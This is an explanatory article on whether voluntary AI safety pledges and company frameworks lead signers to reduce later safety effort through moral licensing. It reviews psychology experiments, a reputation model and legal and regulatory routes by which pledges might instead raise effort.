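# Moral Licensing from AI Safety Pledges and Voluntary Commitments

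## What moral licensing means and what AI developers and governments have pledged

Moral licensing is the claimed tendency to behave worse, or to try less hard, after doing something good. Psychologists study it mostly through experiments on individuals. Participants perform, recall or imagine a good act, then get a chance to give to charity, cheat on a task or judge a job applicant. Researchers compare their behavior with that of people who skipped the first step.

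The idea matters for AI safety because so much of the field depends on promises. Since 2023, the companies that build the most capable AI systems, and many governments, have publicly promised to test those systems, protect them from theft and hold them back if they prove too dangerous. "Pledge" here means any such voluntary promise or statement, from an open letter to a company's own rulebook. People who ask for a pledge hope it will increase the signer's effort. But if signing feels like a good deed in itself, a firm or ministry might think it has done its part and do less than if nobody had asked it to sign.

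That would do real harm, since pledges often stand in for law. The companies that made voluntary commitments to the White House in 2023 intended them to last until regulation on substantially the same issues came into force, according to the text OpenAI reprinted in *Moving AI governance forward* (2023). If signing lowers effort in the meantime, the public is worse off than it would be without the pledge.

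### The Princeton experiments

The studies that brought moral licensing to prominence were about individuals, not companies. In *Moral Credentials and the Expression of Prejudice*, Monin and Miller (2001) hypothesized that people who have just shown a lack of prejudice feel freer to voice an opinion that could sound prejudiced.

In their first experiment, about 200 Princeton students filled in an anonymous survey. One group marked as right or wrong five statements about women that were worded to be easy to reject, such as "Most women are not really smart". A second group got the same statements with "some" in place of "most", and a third got none. As intended, the "most" group rejected more statements, an average of 4.15 compared with 2.49 in the "some" group. Everyone then imagined managing a small cement company that needed a representative to bargain with foremen on building sites, and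 rated whether the job suited one sex better. On a seven-point scale where 4 is neutral and higher numbers favour a man, men in the "most" group averaged 5.1, compared with 4.4 for men in the "some" group and 4.6 for men who saw no statements.

Women averaged 4.3 or 4.4 in all three groups. Monin and Miller had not expected this, and suggested that the statements had left the women feeling insulted, while the men felt good about themselves. They also ruled out the possibility that merely reading crudely sexist statements had caused the men's result. Another 39 men read the statements and rated only how ambiguous they were, and their later answers did not shift, so the effect depended on having the chance to reject the statements.

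The second experiment replaced the statements with a hiring choice, in which 132 students each picked one of five applicants for a job at a consulting firm. The applicant with the best record was a white woman, a Black man or a white man, depending on the group, and the other four were always white men. The students then answered either the cement question or a parallel one about hiring an officer for a police force with a history of racist jokes among its officers. Students whose best applicant was a woman or a Black man favoured a man or a white officer more strongly than those whose best applicant was a white man (4.8 against 4.4), and this time women showed the effect as much as men did.

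A third experiment, with only 30 students, tested whether the licence depends on an audience. Some students made both choices for the same experimenter, while others made the second for a different experimenter who didn't know about the first choice. The two groups averaged 4.9 and 4.8, compared with 4.2 for students who had never had a Black star to choose. Groups of about ten people provide only weak evidence, but Monin and Miller concluded that part of the licence comes from how people see themselves and would remain even if nobody were watching.

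The first act in these experiments required very little of the students. Picking the best candidate on a shortlist reveals almost nothing about a person's attitude to women, yet the students acted as though it had settled the question. This understandably worries people who watch companies sign open letters. But the shifts were only around half a point on a seven-point scale, in answer to a hypothetical question. *Influences of Past Moral Behavior on Future Behavior* (2024), by Ferguson, Kaufmann and colleagues, reports that a later replication across many sites found a much smaller effect (0.15 standard deviations, against 0.87 in the original).

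### Credits, credentials and consistency

Under Ferguson and colleagues' definition, moral licensing occurs when people who have done something good go on to behave worse than comparable people who have not. Behaving worse includes doing less good, such as donating less, as well as doing more harm, such as cheating more. Licensing at an AI developer could therefore occur without a scandal, for example if its safety team stayed slightly smaller than it otherwise would have been.

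*Moral Self-Licensing* (Merritt, Effron and Monin, 2010) describes two psychological accounts of why moral licensing happens. In the moral credits account, good acts build up a balance, as in a bank, and later lapses draw it down. The person recognises the lapse but feels entitled to it. In the moral credentials account, the good act changes how the later act looks. For example, someone who has shown that he is not sexist can prefer a man for a job and see this preference as sound judgement. If a lab cut short the testing of a new model, managers relying on credits would think they had cut a corner and earned the right to, while managers relying on credentials would think that people as careful as themselves must have had a good engineering reason.

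Merritt and colleagues point out that credits run out and that using them should leave people feeling worse about themselves, whereas credentials can cover any number of later acts as long as each one can be interpreted innocently. A pledge that worked through credits would therefore excuse a limited number of lapses, while one that worked through credentials might excuse lapses for years. Most of the experiments available in 2010 fitted either account, so they cannot settle which effect to expect.

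Both accounts predict that signers' safety standards will slip in grey areas, such as how long outside testers get with a model or how much weight a worrying result carries. Credentials, as Ferguson and colleagues summarise the theory, excuse a later act only if it is ambiguous and in the same domain as the good one, so proof that one is not sexist does nothing to excuse theft. Credits can excuse a wider range of acts, but they fail when the later act is both plainly wrong and in the same domain, because then the person looks like a hypocrite. Laxity about safety is in the same domain as a safety pledge, so neither account predicts that a signer will openly release a model that its own rules forbid.

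AI pledges fit the experiments awkwardly because a pledge only promises a future good deed. Psychologists use the term prospective licensing for cases in which a good act that a person has only planned or promised licenses worse behavior. In one experiment that Merritt and colleagues describe, people said how likely they would be to donate blood in an ideal world, and then how likely they really were to donate. Their second answers were much lower than those of people who were asked only about the real world. Stating the good intention seems to have made them feel free to admit that they would not act on it.

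The opposite pattern is moral consistency, in which one good act makes further good acts more likely. A classic example is the foot-in-the-door technique, in which people who agree to a small request, such as a short telephone survey, are later more likely to agree to a large one, such as letting a team of strangers inspect their home for two hours. Monin and Miller acknowledged that this contradicts their own result. They suggested that refusing the large request would undermine the earlier kindness by showing that the person helps only when it is easy. In their own experiments, by contrast, the first act changed the meaning of an ambiguous second one. They therefore expected people to act more consistently when the second choice more plainly tests the same value, and suggested this as an idea for later research. If this holds for pledges, signers should be more likely to act consistently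 with a precise promise than with a vague one, which leaves more room for licensing.

All of this concerns individual people. A company sets its safety budget through meetings, forecasts and arguments between departments, and it is far from obvious that a feeling of having done one's part would affect the result.

### Four kinds of pledge

AI pledges vary widely in what they require of signers. Statements of concern require little more than a signature. The best-known is a single sentence from May 2023 that placed the risk of extinction from AI alongside pandemics and nuclear war. OpenAI has since gone a little further, quoting its chief scientist's call for "extreme caution" and asking for shared standards on when development should slow or stop. Until such standards exist, the company remains free to decide what it does.

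AI companies have made joint commitments to governments about their conduct. On 21 July 2023, Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Inflection, Meta, Microsoft and OpenAI made eight voluntary commitments to the White House (Ee and O'Brien, *Putting New AI Lab Commitments in Context*, 2023). Among other things, they promised to have experts try to draw dangerous behaviour out of their models ("red-teaming"), to protect model weights (the files of numbers that make a trained system work), and to publish reports on what new models can and cannot do. Eight more companies joined in September. The White House described the pledges as a "bridge to government action" (*Biden-Harris Administration Secures Voluntary Commitments from Eight Additional Artificial Intelligence Companies*, 2023).

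The text commits companies to publish reports for all significant new public releases within its scope, but only to "work toward" sharing information with one another and with governments. Where the July version mentions particular models, it covers only those more powerful than any then on the market. Ee and O'Brien noticed a larger gap. The companies promised to red-team but did not say how the results would affect the decision to release. By Monin and Miller's reasoning, moral licensing could occur where a commitment is ambiguous in this way.

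Company safety frameworks are published rules on which risks a developer tests for and what it does when a model reaches a threshold. OpenAI published its Preparedness Framework in December 2023, according to its *An Update on our Voluntary Commitments and Safety Frameworks* (2025). In principle, frameworks are the most demanding kind of pledge, because they can require a developer to stop. METR, a research organisation that evaluates AI models, found in *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* (2025) that the policies it compared set conditions for halting development and deployment if safeguards fall short.

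Frameworks and joint commitments overlap. At the AI summit in Seoul in May 2024, sixteen companies each pledged to publish a safety framework by the next summit, in France. According to the copy of the text in AGORA's *Frontier AI Safety Commitments, AI Seoul Summit 2024* (2024), they also pledged not to develop or deploy a model at all if they could not keep its risks below their thresholds. The companies set these thresholds themselves, with input from "trusted actors", including their home governments as appropriate.

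In declarations, states call on governments to cooperate, usually in general terms. On 21 May 2024, at the same summit, leaders of ten countries and the European Union agreed to the Seoul Declaration, affirming their "common dedication" to international cooperation and dialogue on AI (*The Seoul Declaration by countries attending the AI Seoul Summit*, Australian Department of Industry, 2024). Any moral licensing would look different in a government than in a company, since a government that felt it had dealt with AI safety at a summit might delay a law or underfund a testing institute.

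### Breaking a pledge and doing less because of it

Critics of AI pledges usually ask whether the signers kept them. Whether signing lowered their effort is a separate question. A firm can keep its pledge and still do less than it would have done without signing, or break its pledge and do more. Suppose two firms would each have spent $70 million on safety if they had signed nothing.

| | Firm A | Firm B |
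|---|---|---|
| Would have spent unsigned | 70 | 70 |
| Promised | 80 | 60 |
| Actually spent | 75 | 65 |
| Kept its word? | No, 5 short | Yes, 5 over |
| Change from signing | +5 | −5 |

Moral licensing fits a firm that exceeds its safety pledge but does less for safety than it would have done without the pledge. It doesn't fit a firm that breaks its pledge but still does more for safety than it would have done without one.

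The deciding figure is the 70, which represents counterfactual effort, or what the signer would have done without signing. A compliance score leaves this out and measures follow-through, the share of what a firm promised that it can be shown to have done. By that measure, Firm A scores 94% (75 out of 80) and Firm B scores 100%. Real scores have the same limit. *Do AI Companies Make Good on Voluntary Commitments to the White House?* reports an average score of 52% across sixteen companies, based on their public disclosures.

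Firm B promises less than it was going to do anyway, and something close to this happened in 2023. The law firm Slaughter and May, reviewing the reception of the White House commitments, noted that the companies already red-teamed their models before release and that several already published some information about them. A promise to continue existing practices is easy to keep, and if it is worded loosely enough, a company can cut back without breaking it.

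In laboratory experiments, researchers randomly choose who gets the chance to do the good act, so the control group shows how people behave without it. AI developers choose for themselves whether to sign a pledge. Those that sign may have cared more about safety beforehand, or had more to fear from regulators. Because of this selection problem, a plain comparison of signers with non-signers cannot show how the signers would have behaved without the pledge.

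Even a reliable 70 would not explain why Firm B spends less. It might do so because its managers feel virtuous, or because the pledge persuaded legislators to drop a bill that would have forced it to spend the full amount. In the second case, the pledge would have lowered the firm's effort, but not through moral licensing.

Three views of AI pledges follow from this. On the licensing view, signing lowers later effort because signers feel they have done their part or come to see their lapses as innocent. On the consistency view, signing raises later effort because signers want to live up to their public statements and others can hold them to those statements. On the interests view, money, competition and politics determine how much a signer does, and a firm signs when signing requires little of it or when it hopes for preemption, which means reducing the demand for binding rules by acting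 voluntarily.

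## The case that signing a pledge lowers later effort

The licensing view applies to AI pledges only if a promise alone can license worse behavior, and several experiments suggest that it can.

### Credit for good deeds not yet done

Cascio and Plant (2015), in *Prospective moral licensing*, ran four studies in which some participants expected to do something good later, such as taking part in a fundraiser or giving blood. In two studies, participants then made a decision that could reveal racial bias, and in the other two they answered questions about their racial attitudes. Those who expected to do good showed more bias than controls. Babu (2018), in *How we use good deeds to justify immoral behaviour*, describes a result of this kind, in which people who expected to do good were more likely to judge a white candidate more suitable for a job than a Black one.

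Pacific Standard's *Planning to Do Good Tomorrow Gives Us Permission to Be Bad Today* describes one of the four studies, which involved 94 undergraduates, nearly 80% of them white and none Black. The researchers asked some of them whether they would be willing to donate blood if a drive were held in the next few weeks, and the 25 who said yes formed the "moral" group. Another 29 answered a question that involved no ethical choice, and 27 received no request. Everyone then rated their agreement with 20 statements about Black people, some of them crudely racist. The willing donors expressed significantly more prejudice than either other group, although none had yet given blood.

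The comparison may be biased because the 25 students put themselves in the moral group by saying yes, while the other two groups presumably included people who would have said no. The study understates the effect if willing blood donors were already less prejudiced than average, and overstates it if they were more prejudiced. The groups are also small.

Cascio and Plant concluded that their participants used moral credits rather than credentials, since planning a good deed, giving blood, licensed even open agreement with racist statements. For AI pledges, this would mean that a promise can excuse clear lapses as well as ambiguous ones. But credits should excuse much less when a company underfunds security, because a safety pledge directly concerns security spending, whereas giving blood is unrelated to race.

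*Moral Licensing* (Donnelly, 2024) lists two other studies with similar results. In one, people who anticipated giving to charity cheated more beforehand. In the other, merely imagining environmentally friendly behavior made people less willing to do similar things later. The second is closer to the worry about pledges because the imagined act and the later reluctance concern the same cause. *When virtue leads to villainy*, a review by Effron and Conway (2015), also says that planning to do good is enough for licensing, as is seeing members of one's own group do good. If so, engineers at an AI company could feel licensed by a pledge that only their chief executive signed.

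### Token support and the price of the first act

Signing a statement is also public and requires almost nothing of the signer. Researchers have studied both features, and the results support the licensing view less than its proponents might hope.

*The Nature of Slacktivism* (Kristofferson, White and Peloza, 2014) studied token support, meaning small displays such as wearing a pin, signing a petition or joining a Facebook group. Participants showed token support for a cause either publicly or privately, and the researchers then asked them for something more substantial, such as money or time. Those who had shown support privately helped more. The researchers' explanation was that people want both to look good to others and to act in line with their own values. A public token satisfies the first wish, leaving people little reason to do more, while a private token draws their attention to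 their values.

The public group helped about as much as people who had given no token. This is not moral licensing, which would have pushed help below that level. Publicity seems instead to have removed a benefit that the private token brought. The result would still disappoint anyone who hoped that signing a pledge publicly would lead a company to do more.

Gneezy, Imas and colleagues (2012), in *Paying to Be Nice*, proposed that people learn what kind of person they are partly from what their good deeds cost them. Someone who gives up money has evidence of being generous and goes on to act generously. A good deed that costs nothing provides hardly any such evidence, so the person has less reason to be consistent afterwards and may even do less good. A laboratory experiment and a large field experiment both supported this account.

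AI pledges vary widely in how much they demand, from the one-sentence statement on extinction risk to the Seoul promise to hold back models that are too dangerous, which could cost a company a great deal of revenue if it ever had to honour it. On this account, the statement is more likely to license lower effort later. But a conditional promise requires almost nothing of a company when it is first made, so for a while even the Seoul pledge may work like an undemanding one.

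### A model that needs no feelings

So far the argument rests on how people feel about themselves, which may matter little to a company. *Moral Licensing* (Hong, Tirole and Zhang, 2026) addresses this objection better than more experiments on guilt and virtue would, because it derives licensing from reputation alone. A perfectly calculating signer would therefore show the effect too.

In their model, each person has some motivation to do good, *v*, which nobody else can observe. Doing good costs *c*. People also care about their reputation, which is the audience's best guess at their *v* after seeing what they did, and the weight they put on it is *μ*. When there is only one good act to perform, everyone whose motivation exceeds a threshold *k* performs it, and the threshold solves

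k − c + μG = 0

where *G*, the image gain, is the average motivation of those who act minus the average motivation of those who do not. At the threshold, a person's own motivation plus the value of the better reputation exactly covers the cost. A larger image gain lowers the threshold, and more people act.

Hong and colleagues then add a second setting. Everyone sees public acts, but only some people see private ones, and those people see the person's public conduct as well. Call the public threshold *p* and the private threshold *q*. In the usual case *p* is the lower of the two, so some people behave well only in public. The private threshold solves

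q − c + μ × (average v above q − average v between p and q) = 0

A public act changes the second average. Without one, people who fail to act in private look like everyone else who fails to act, including the most selfish. People who behaved well in public have already separated themselves from the most selfish, so the audience places them somewhere in the middle even if they do nothing in private. They have less reputation to lose by doing nothing, and some who would otherwise have acted in private do not.

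A small example, with illustrative numbers that are not from the paper, shows the size of this effect. Suppose motivation is spread evenly between 0 and 1, the cost is 0.6 and the weight on reputation is 0.4. With no public act, the average motivation is 0.7 among people who act and 0.2 among those who don't, so the image gain is 0.5. The threshold is then 0.6 − 0.4 × 0.5 = 0.4, and 60% of people act.

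Now suppose the audience has already watched everyone with a motivation above 0.3 do something good in public. Those who then act in private have an average motivation of 0.73, and those who behaved well only in public average 0.38, so acting in private improves a person's image by just 0.35. The threshold rises to 0.6 − 0.4 × 0.35 = 0.46, and only 54% act. The 6% who no longer act have a motivation between 0.4 and 0.46, and would have acted in private if they had not first had the chance to do good in public.

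| Who performs the public act | Image gain from acting in private | Private threshold | Share who act in private |
|---|---|---|---|
| There is no public act | 0.50 | 0.40 | 60% |
| Everyone | 0.50 | 0.40 | 60% |
| The most motivated 90% | 0.45 | 0.42 | 58% |
| The most motivated 70% | 0.35 | 0.46 | 54% |
| The most motivated 50% | 0.25 | 0.50 | 50% |

In the model, a public act that everyone performs reveals nothing about anyone, so it doesn't change how people behave in private. Gneezy and colleagues expect nearly the reverse. They think a gesture that requires no sacrifice, and that anyone would make, is the most likely to license worse behavior, because people learn nothing about themselves from it and so have nothing to live up to. Under the model, only an informative gesture can license worse behavior, so a pledge that requires nothing of companies and that all of them sign should be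 harmless.

Hong and colleagues also work out a version of the model in which people are trying to impress themselves, as in most psychology experiments, and do not know that a second moral choice is coming. The formula for the second threshold has the same form, so an act that everybody performs still licenses nothing. Explaining why psychologists find licensing after easy acts therefore requires a further ingredient, such as people giving themselves more credit than the act deserves.

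### More good conduct in public, less in private

The table treats public conduct as given, but in the full model people also choose how to behave in public, and they have an extra reason to behave well there. A good public act impresses the general audience, and it also limits the damage with the people who will see them do nothing in private. If *t* is the share of a person's acts that are public and *s* is the share that are private, the public threshold solves

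p − c + μ × [(average v above p − average v below p) + (s/t) × (average v between p and q − average v below p)] = 0

The first bracket is the ordinary image gain. The second is the repair effect, which takes little effort to obtain when *t* is small, because one or two public good deeds then improve a person's standing with a large private audience. Hong and colleagues call this cheap signaling. People therefore behave better in public than they would if all their acts were equally visible, and worse in private. As more of life becomes public, the same repair takes more effort, and fewer people behave well in public. Those who still do stand out more, which better protects their image in private, so private conduct declines as well.

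Total good conduct need not fall. With the numbers used above, the public threshold settles at 0.3 when about 48% of a person's acts are public. Then 70% of people behave well in public and 54% in private, for an overall rate of about 62%, slightly higher than the 60% without the public–private distinction. The overall rate peaks at 67% when a sixth of all acts are public, then falls back to 60% as that share grows. In this example, good conduct mostly shifts from private acts to public ones.

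This result supports pledges only if a public good deed is worth as much to society as a private one. That assumption is reasonable for two donations to charity, but not for a signature and a security team, because a signature by itself protects nobody. If the public act is worth nothing beyond what it reveals about the signer, the fall from 60% to 54% in private is a pure loss.

### The Wuhan experiment

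Hong and colleagues tested the model on 179 students at Wuhan University in October 2022. Each student had 100 yuan, about $14, and could spend 20 of it to give a low-paid street cleaner 30 yuan for lunch. There were five cleaners and five student observers. In the version with two cleaners in public, a donor made one decision for both of them, which all five observers would see, and one decision for the other three cleaners, which only three of the five observers would see. Every student decided for six versions, from none of the cleaners in public to all five, and the researchers then carried out one at random.

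The observers rated each donor's generosity from 0 to 5, and the donor received 5 yuan per point in the high-stakes sessions and 3 yuan per point in the low-stakes ones. The observers earned a fixed fee, so they had no financial reason to rate anyone up or down.

Students gave at similar rates when all their decisions were private (59%) and when all were public (57%). Mixing private and public decisions changed their behavior a great deal. The table shows the odds of giving (the chance of giving divided by the chance of not giving) relative to the all-private version, which is set to 1.

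| Cleaners in public, out of five | Odds of giving in public | Odds of giving in private |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 3.3 | 0.55 |
| 2 | 2.4 | 0.32 |
| 3 | 1.4 | 0.24 |
| 4 | 1.2 | 0.21 |

Both columns fall as the public group grows, as the model predicts. The private column shows the licensing effect, which is large. The last two figures in the public column are less certain, because the 1.2 is not statistically distinguishable from 1, and neither is the 1.4 once Hong and colleagues correct for the number of comparisons they made.

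They also report that 134 of the 179 students, or 75%, followed a pattern that fits the theory, although only 10 of the 1,024 possible combinations of answers do. But 51 of those students either always gave or never gave, which is not evidence of licensing in particular. Another 38 gave only in public, and only while the public group was small enough. The remaining 45, a quarter of the sample, followed the pattern that matches licensing. They gave in private when everything was private but stopped once enough of their giving was public. All but six of them were in the high-stakes sessions.

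Total giving did not rise or fall steadily as more of it became public. In the low-stakes sessions, students gave more overall when their giving to one cleaner was public than when all of it was private or all of it was public. In the high-stakes sessions, making their giving to two cleaners public lowered the total below both of those levels. The high-stakes group had more reason to care about its reputation, so this drop is bad news if companies resemble that group.

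The observers' ratings show the cushion directly, though they come from only three people. These observers could see both decisions in the high-stakes version that the researchers carried out. All three awarded 5 points to donors who gave in both settings and 0 to donors who gave in neither. Donors who gave only in public received 2 points from two observers and 0 from the third, so two of the three judged private selfishness less harshly when the donor had given in public.

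Because the reputations were worth cash, the experiment shows that people notice and respond when good conduct stops paying, but not that anyone felt they had done their part. This is less of a drawback for AI pledges than it would be in psychology, because a company is more likely to respond to a fall in the return on its reputation than to feel virtuous. A bigger worry is that the students, unlike managers, saw all six versions side by side, which made the differences in visibility hard to miss.

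Hong and colleagues also cite data from Red Cross fundraising campaigns and controlled experiments, in which donors responded more to the first request in a charity campaign and less to later requests from other campaigns. In the model, the first request uses up some of the goodwill that later requests depend on. Governments and campaigners have asked AI companies for one pledge after another since 2023. If companies respond like donors, an early, easy request could weaken their response to a later, more important one.

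### From students to AI developers

Everyone can see that an AI company has signed a pledge. Much of its safety work is less visible, including how well it guards its model weights, how many weeks it allows for testing and how many people it assigns to safety. Employees, outside testers, some investors and perhaps officials know about some of this work. The argument is that if the signature has already persuaded them that the company is among the more careful ones, a shortened test or an unfilled safety post does less damage to its reputation with them, so the company has less reason to avoid either.

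Pledges to publish information carry a further risk. Hong and colleagues describe experiments by Cain, Loewenstein and Moore in which advisers had to disclose a conflict of interest to the people they advised. These advisers gave more self-serving recommendations than those who disclosed nothing, apparently because the warning made it seem fair to favor their own interests. A company that has published a frank report on a model's dangers could similarly come to think it fair to release the model. The advisers had no choice about disclosing, though, and Hong and colleagues regard the effect as a different kind of licensing from the one they model.

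Applying these findings to AI pledges is extrapolation, because the experiments involved students, donors and advisers, and none measured what an AI company did after signing a pledge. Critics of AI pledges have made related claims about complacency in people other than the signers. An opinion article in the Portland Press Herald, written a month after the White House commitments of July 2023, argued that voluntary commitments tend to offer "false assurance", an illusion of safety while nothing changes in practice. This claim is about what the public believes, and the article does not mention moral licensing, which concerns the signer's own behavior.

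The model also fits the industry only loosely in several places. Licensing by reputation needs an audience that sees some of the private work. If nobody outside a small team ever learns how long testing took, the company gains no reputation by testing properly and loses none by cutting it short. In the numerical example, the threshold would then be 0.6 and only 40% would act, with or without a public signature, so the low effort would come from the secrecy rather than the pledge.

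In the model, the number of signers also matters. Sixteen companies signed the Seoul commitments, and the more of the industry a pledge covers, the less a signature reveals about any one company. On the reputational account, near-universal pledges should therefore give signers very little license to reduce later effort. The more worrying pledges are those that a good part of the industry signs and the rest refuses. Campaigners tend to value these same pledges because they separate careful companies from careless ones.

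Licensing research is also hard to apply to effort. Ferguson and colleagues found a reliable licensing effect only in studies where the later act was bad, such as cheating, and keeping a safety team too small looks more like failing to do a good deed. The Wuhan students did fail to do good deeds, but they had cash incentives to manage their reputations. The simplest way a pledge could reduce private effort is that the same few people have to write the public reports and run the tests. Hong and colleagues' model leaves this out because they assume that one good act does not use up resources needed for another.

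Observers can also see licensing where there is none. Suppose competition makes careful testing more expensive, because each week of delay now loses more customers. In the model, the company then behaves worse in private and better in public, since public good deeds have become more useful for repairing its image. An outsider would see the company sign more pledges while testing less, and might well blame the pledges, although competition caused both changes.

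The comparison is weakest in that an AI pledge usually concerns the same work the company might neglect, while the Wuhan students who gave in public had made no promise about what they would do in private. A company that promises to protect its model weights and then skimps on security has broken its word, and people who find out may think worse of it than of a company that promised nothing. Hong and colleagues allow for this by adding a penalty for hypocrisy, which lowers the reputation of anyone who behaves well only in public. As the penalty grows, fewer people behave well in public and more do so in private. In the numerical example, a penalty of 0.2, on the same scale as motivation, is enough to bring both thresholds to 0.4. Licensing then disappears, but the share of people who behave well in private only recovers to the 60% who would have done so anyway.

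## The case that pledges raise later effort

Defenders of pledges have two reasons to expect the opposite of licensing. People like to act consistently with what they have already done, and others can hold a company to its word. Psychologists have tested the first reason in many experiments, though only on individuals. The second applies better to companies, but its support is mostly argument and a few recent laws.

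### Agreeing to a small request

The strongest experimental support comes from foot-in-the-door studies, in which researchers follow a small request with a larger one. Ferguson and colleagues pooled 37 results from studies in which both requests were for help. People who had received the small request first were more helpful afterwards by an average of 0.44 standard deviations (95% confidence interval 0.29 to 0.59). If 30% of people would agree to the large request on its own, then by a standard conversion, an effect of this size means that about 49% would agree after the small one.

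In the other studies where the later act was good, such as donating or volunteering, the first good deed had almost no effect (0.03), so those studies support neither consistency nor licensing.

The usual explanation is self-perception theory, which holds that people infer what they are like partly from their own conduct. Someone who has agreed to wear a button for a good cause concludes that she supports it and acts accordingly. The theory predicts more consistency when the first act required a sacrifice and when both acts serve the same cause. Ferguson and colleagues tested both predictions and found that neither factor mattered once they allowed for overlap between types of study. Their measure of sacrifice was crude, since they only compared acts people performed with acts they recalled or imagined. Still, the result gives little support to Gneezy and colleagues' proposal that people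 act more consistently with a pledge when it requires a greater sacrifice.

A pledge is also hard to place in that comparison. Ferguson and colleagues counted signing a petition as a performed act and agreeing to do something later as a hypothetical one. Signing a safety pledge involves both. Before they corrected for overlap, performed acts led to slightly more good behavior afterwards (0.16) and hypothetical acts led to slightly less (0.17).

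The foot-in-the-door studies were small, with a median of 74 participants. Ferguson and colleagues also suggest that researchers who saw people help less after a small request may have left the result unpublished before 2001, when Monin and Miller made licensing a publishable finding. Their two statistical checks for missing studies disagreed. One found signs of missing studies, and correcting for them gave an estimate of 0.47, slightly larger than the original.

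A bigger problem in applying this to AI developers is that the review excluded decisions by organisations and any behavior measured after the first session. The experiments show that people remain helpful for about an hour, but a safety pledge has to last through years of budgets and product launches.

Governments have also made escalating requests of AI companies, from the White House's testing and reporting commitments in 2023 to the promise at Seoul in 2024 to hold back models that are too dangerous. If companies behaved like the participants in foot-in-the-door experiments, each signature would make the next one easier to get. In the Red Cross data that Hong and colleagues cite, donors instead responded less to later requests. But those requests came from other campaigns, while foot-in-the-door researchers make both requests within a single session.

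Research on pledges themselves comes mainly from environmental psychology, where people formally promise to change their behavior. Lokhorst, Werner and colleagues reviewed this work in *Commitment and Behavior Change* (2013) and called the results mixed. Later researchers credit their meta-analysis with showing that commitments work across environmental behaviors, especially in combination with other measures. If so, signing a pledge with no follow-up would be the weakest version of the technique.

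*Committed Dishonesty*, a meta-analysis of experiments on cheating and lying, found that people who committed themselves to a norm, for example by signing an oath, behaved more honestly, while people who felt committed to other individuals or interacted with them behaved less honestly. Both effects were small. Staff at an AI company have both kinds of commitment, since the company's pledge commits them to a norm and their daily work ties them to colleagues who want the product released.

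### Progress towards a goal or commitment to it

Licensing and consistency could both be real if people can see the same good deed either as progress towards a goal or as commitment to it. Someone who has gone running three times this week might decide that she has earned a rest, or that she is a runner and should go again. *A matter of perspective* (Susewind and Hoelzl, 2014) tested this in two experiments. When participants thought about their past behavior as progress towards a personal goal, those with a past good deed made less moral effort afterwards than those whose past behavior was morally neutral. When participants thought about it as commitment to the goal, a past good deed tended to lead to more effort.

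A safety pledge is likely to be read as a commitment when a company signs it, because the company has not yet made any progress to count. This changes once companies publish updates listing what they have completed and outsiders convert the White House commitments into percentage scores. Both make a pledge look like a list that can be finished. This effect should be stronger for a one-off task, such as publishing a safety framework, than for a standing duty, such as testing every new model.

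How campaigners respond to a pledge could matter for the same reason. One reader of the Center for AI Safety's newsletter, who reports a fair amount of experience with voluntary commitments in other industries, complained that critics discourage companies by dismissing each new framework and then demanding the next thing. The reader wanted critics to call the frameworks great and add that "the work isn't done yet". On Susewind and Hoelzl's account, a company that hears the praise is likely to think about the progress it has made, and the reminder turns its attention back to the goal.

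But the evidence is too thin to support much advice about wording. Conway and Peetz (2012), in *When does feeling moral actually make you a better person?*, reported a similar split. Recalling moral conduct in abstract terms made people think about their identity and act consistently, while recalling it in concrete terms led them to compensate. But when other researchers tried to replicate a related result of theirs, people who had recalled a good deed donated more, not less. Ferguson and colleagues then sorted the whole literature into two groups, one for progress and concrete detail and one for commitment and abstract values, and found no reliable difference between them. The test had limited power because only nine results came from studies that explicitly told people to think about progress or consequences.

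### How other people can use a promise

Companies might keep their pledges even if nobody inside them felt a need to be consistent. In *The promises and perils of voluntary commitments for AI safety* (2025), Wildeford argues that a company that makes a public commitment knows the government and the public are watching, and that backsliding can bring outrage and new rules. He adds that this only works if people pay attention.

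Inside a company, a pledge changes who has to justify themselves. An engineer who wants two more weeks of testing would normally have to argue for the delay on its merits. If the company has promised the testing, she can quote the promise, and the manager who wants to ship has to explain why it doesn't apply. She is in a weaker position if the manager ignores her and she wants to go outside the company. California's SB 53, a 2025 law on the most advanced AI models, includes whistleblower protections, but Winshell (2025) reports in *California AI Law Created Illusion of Whistleblower Protections* that late amendments narrowed who qualifies.

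Journalists and watchdogs can quote a promise as well. Gallagher's *AI companies are testing the limits of their own safety commitments* describes the Midas Project, a group that tracks changes to AI companies' safety policies and breaches of them. Google's framework promises new evaluations when an update materially improves a model's performance. After Google released a much stronger version of its Deep Think mode in February 2026, the group asked whether Google had published new evaluations. A spokesperson first pointed to the evaluations of an older model, then said that Google had run additional ones. Without the framework, the group would have had no rule to ask about. But it received only an assurance, which it had no way to check.

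A false promise can also bring lawsuits. The newsletter reader points out that a company that promotes a product by citing its safety practices, and then abandons them, may be liable for deceptive advertising. If its shares trade publicly, it may also be liable for misleading shareholders. Both kinds of claim need a statement specific enough to be false. A court can check a company's statement that outside experts test every major model before release, but not a statement that it takes safety seriously or a promise to "work toward" sharing information, like the one the White House signatories made. The threat of liability therefore gives company lawyers a reason to prefer vague wording, and Monin and Miller's reasoning would predict the most licensing when the wording is vague.

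Wildeford describes another legal route, drawing on *Tort Law and Frontier AI Governance*, by Matthew van der Merwe, Ketan Ramakrishnan and Markus Anderljung. A person harmed by an AI system can sue its developer for negligence. To decide what reasonable care would have involved, courts often look at what similar companies do. Once most developers test for a known danger, and experts agree that they should, a developer that skipped the test looks careless even if it never signed a pledge.

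If this happens, pledges raise effort among companies that did not sign them. Comparing signers with non-signers would then miss this benefit and could make the pledge look useless, because the two groups would end up behaving alike.

To keep a pledge, a company may also hire a testing team, give it a budget and set dates for its reports. According to the newsletter reader, large bureaucracies easily create teams and procedures but find it much harder to change them afterwards, so the work may continue after the enthusiasm has gone. This is plausible, but the reader offers experience rather than data, and an AI company that reorganises often may have less of this inertia than an older manufacturer.

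### From company frameworks to law

To defenders, the most important way pledges can raise later effort is by leading to legislation. Wildeford describes a typical sequence in which individual companies write internal policies, governments and companies turn these into joint commitments, and the practices that prove workable become normal in the industry. If some companies still don't follow these practices, or if the practices prove insufficient, legislators can make them compulsory and add to them. Wildeford gives the example of aviation, where airlines adopted safety practices through industry associations and federal regulators later built on them. A voluntary trial also gives legislators evidence that a rule will not backfire. Aviation had decades to go through these stages, but Wildeford doubts that AI will have as long.

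In the United States, AI safety frameworks went from voluntary promises to legal requirements in little more than two years, starting in California. In July 2025, State Senator Scott Wiener announced amendments to SB 53 in *Senator Wiener Expands AI Bill Into Landmark Transparency Measure*. The amendments turned the bill into a disclosure requirement for the largest AI companies, following the advice of an expert group that Governor Gavin Newsom had convened. Newsom signed the bill that September, and its main provisions took effect on 1 January 2026.

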